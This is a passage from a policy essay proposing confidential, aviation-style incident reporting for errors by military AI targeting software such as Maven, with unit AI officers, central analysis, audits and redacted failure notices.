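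Even a thoroughly investigated accident can be classified as both human error and machine error. Crootof describes the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988 as automation bias, because the combat system displayed the airliner with a fighter's symbol and the crew believed it, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. A report that had to choose between the two categories would have left out the most useful finding, which is that the data were correct but what people saw and said in the control room was wrong.

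### Reporting incidents as aviation does

American aviation has collected such details since 1976 through a program that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses in confidence, and NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The regulator normally does not punish someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The US armed forces separate two kinds of inquiry after an aircraft crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that it can find the cause, and other investigators collect evidence that the services can use for discipline or release to the public.

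A similar system for targeting software could start with very small incidents. An analyst who sees a lorry labelled as a launcher would save the evidence and send a short report, even if nobody had acted on the label. A central team would compare reports, ask developers to test the suspected fault, and warn every unit that uses the model.

Pooling reports reveals patterns that no single unit can see. Suppose a fault causes one noticeable error a month in each of 100 units. One unit would need ten months to collect ten examples and might dismiss each as a fluke. A central team would have ten after the first month, even if only a tenth of the errors were reported to it.

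Someone in the unit has to collect the evidence and pass it on. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed AI officers at unit level. Such an officer could keep track of the model's current limits, collect reports and tell colleagues about changes, much as a flying squadron's safety officer does. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so one officer for every 200 would mean at least 500 officers, and the post would often have to be part-time. An officer who depends on the commander for promotion may also hesitate to restrict a tool the commander wants to use. Also reporting to the central team would reduce this pressure.

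The main objection to incident reporting is that soldiers will not report errors that could end their careers, and that the reports they do make will be kept secret. The secrecy of the Minab inquiry supports this objection, as does the case of the DIA director who lost his job after the agency contradicted the President.

Pilots also have a personal incentive to report faults, because a fault they ignore may kill them. Targeting staff lack this incentive, since the people at risk from a wrong target are usually strangers in another country. Staff may not even know that an error has occurred. A voluntary reporting system would therefore miss many errors, and commands would still need random audits. They should also audit any unit that uses a model heavily but reports no errors.

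Confidentiality for honest mistakes would reduce accountability less than it might seem to. Crootof notes that people who do not act wilfully are generally not criminally liable for accidents in war, so few of those protected would have faced prosecution anyway. As in aviation, the protection should exclude deliberate and criminal acts. A death should still lead to a separate investigation with public findings.

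Secrecy is easier to deal with if each incident produces two documents. The full report, with the target, the sensor and the location, can stay classified. A short notice with only the model version, the conditions in which it fails and what users should check can go to everyone with an account. An enemy who obtained the notice might exploit the weakness, so the central team would sometimes have to delay it or send it to fewer people. That team should not belong to the command that carried out the strike, the vendor or the office that runs Maven, since each has a reason to blame someone else.
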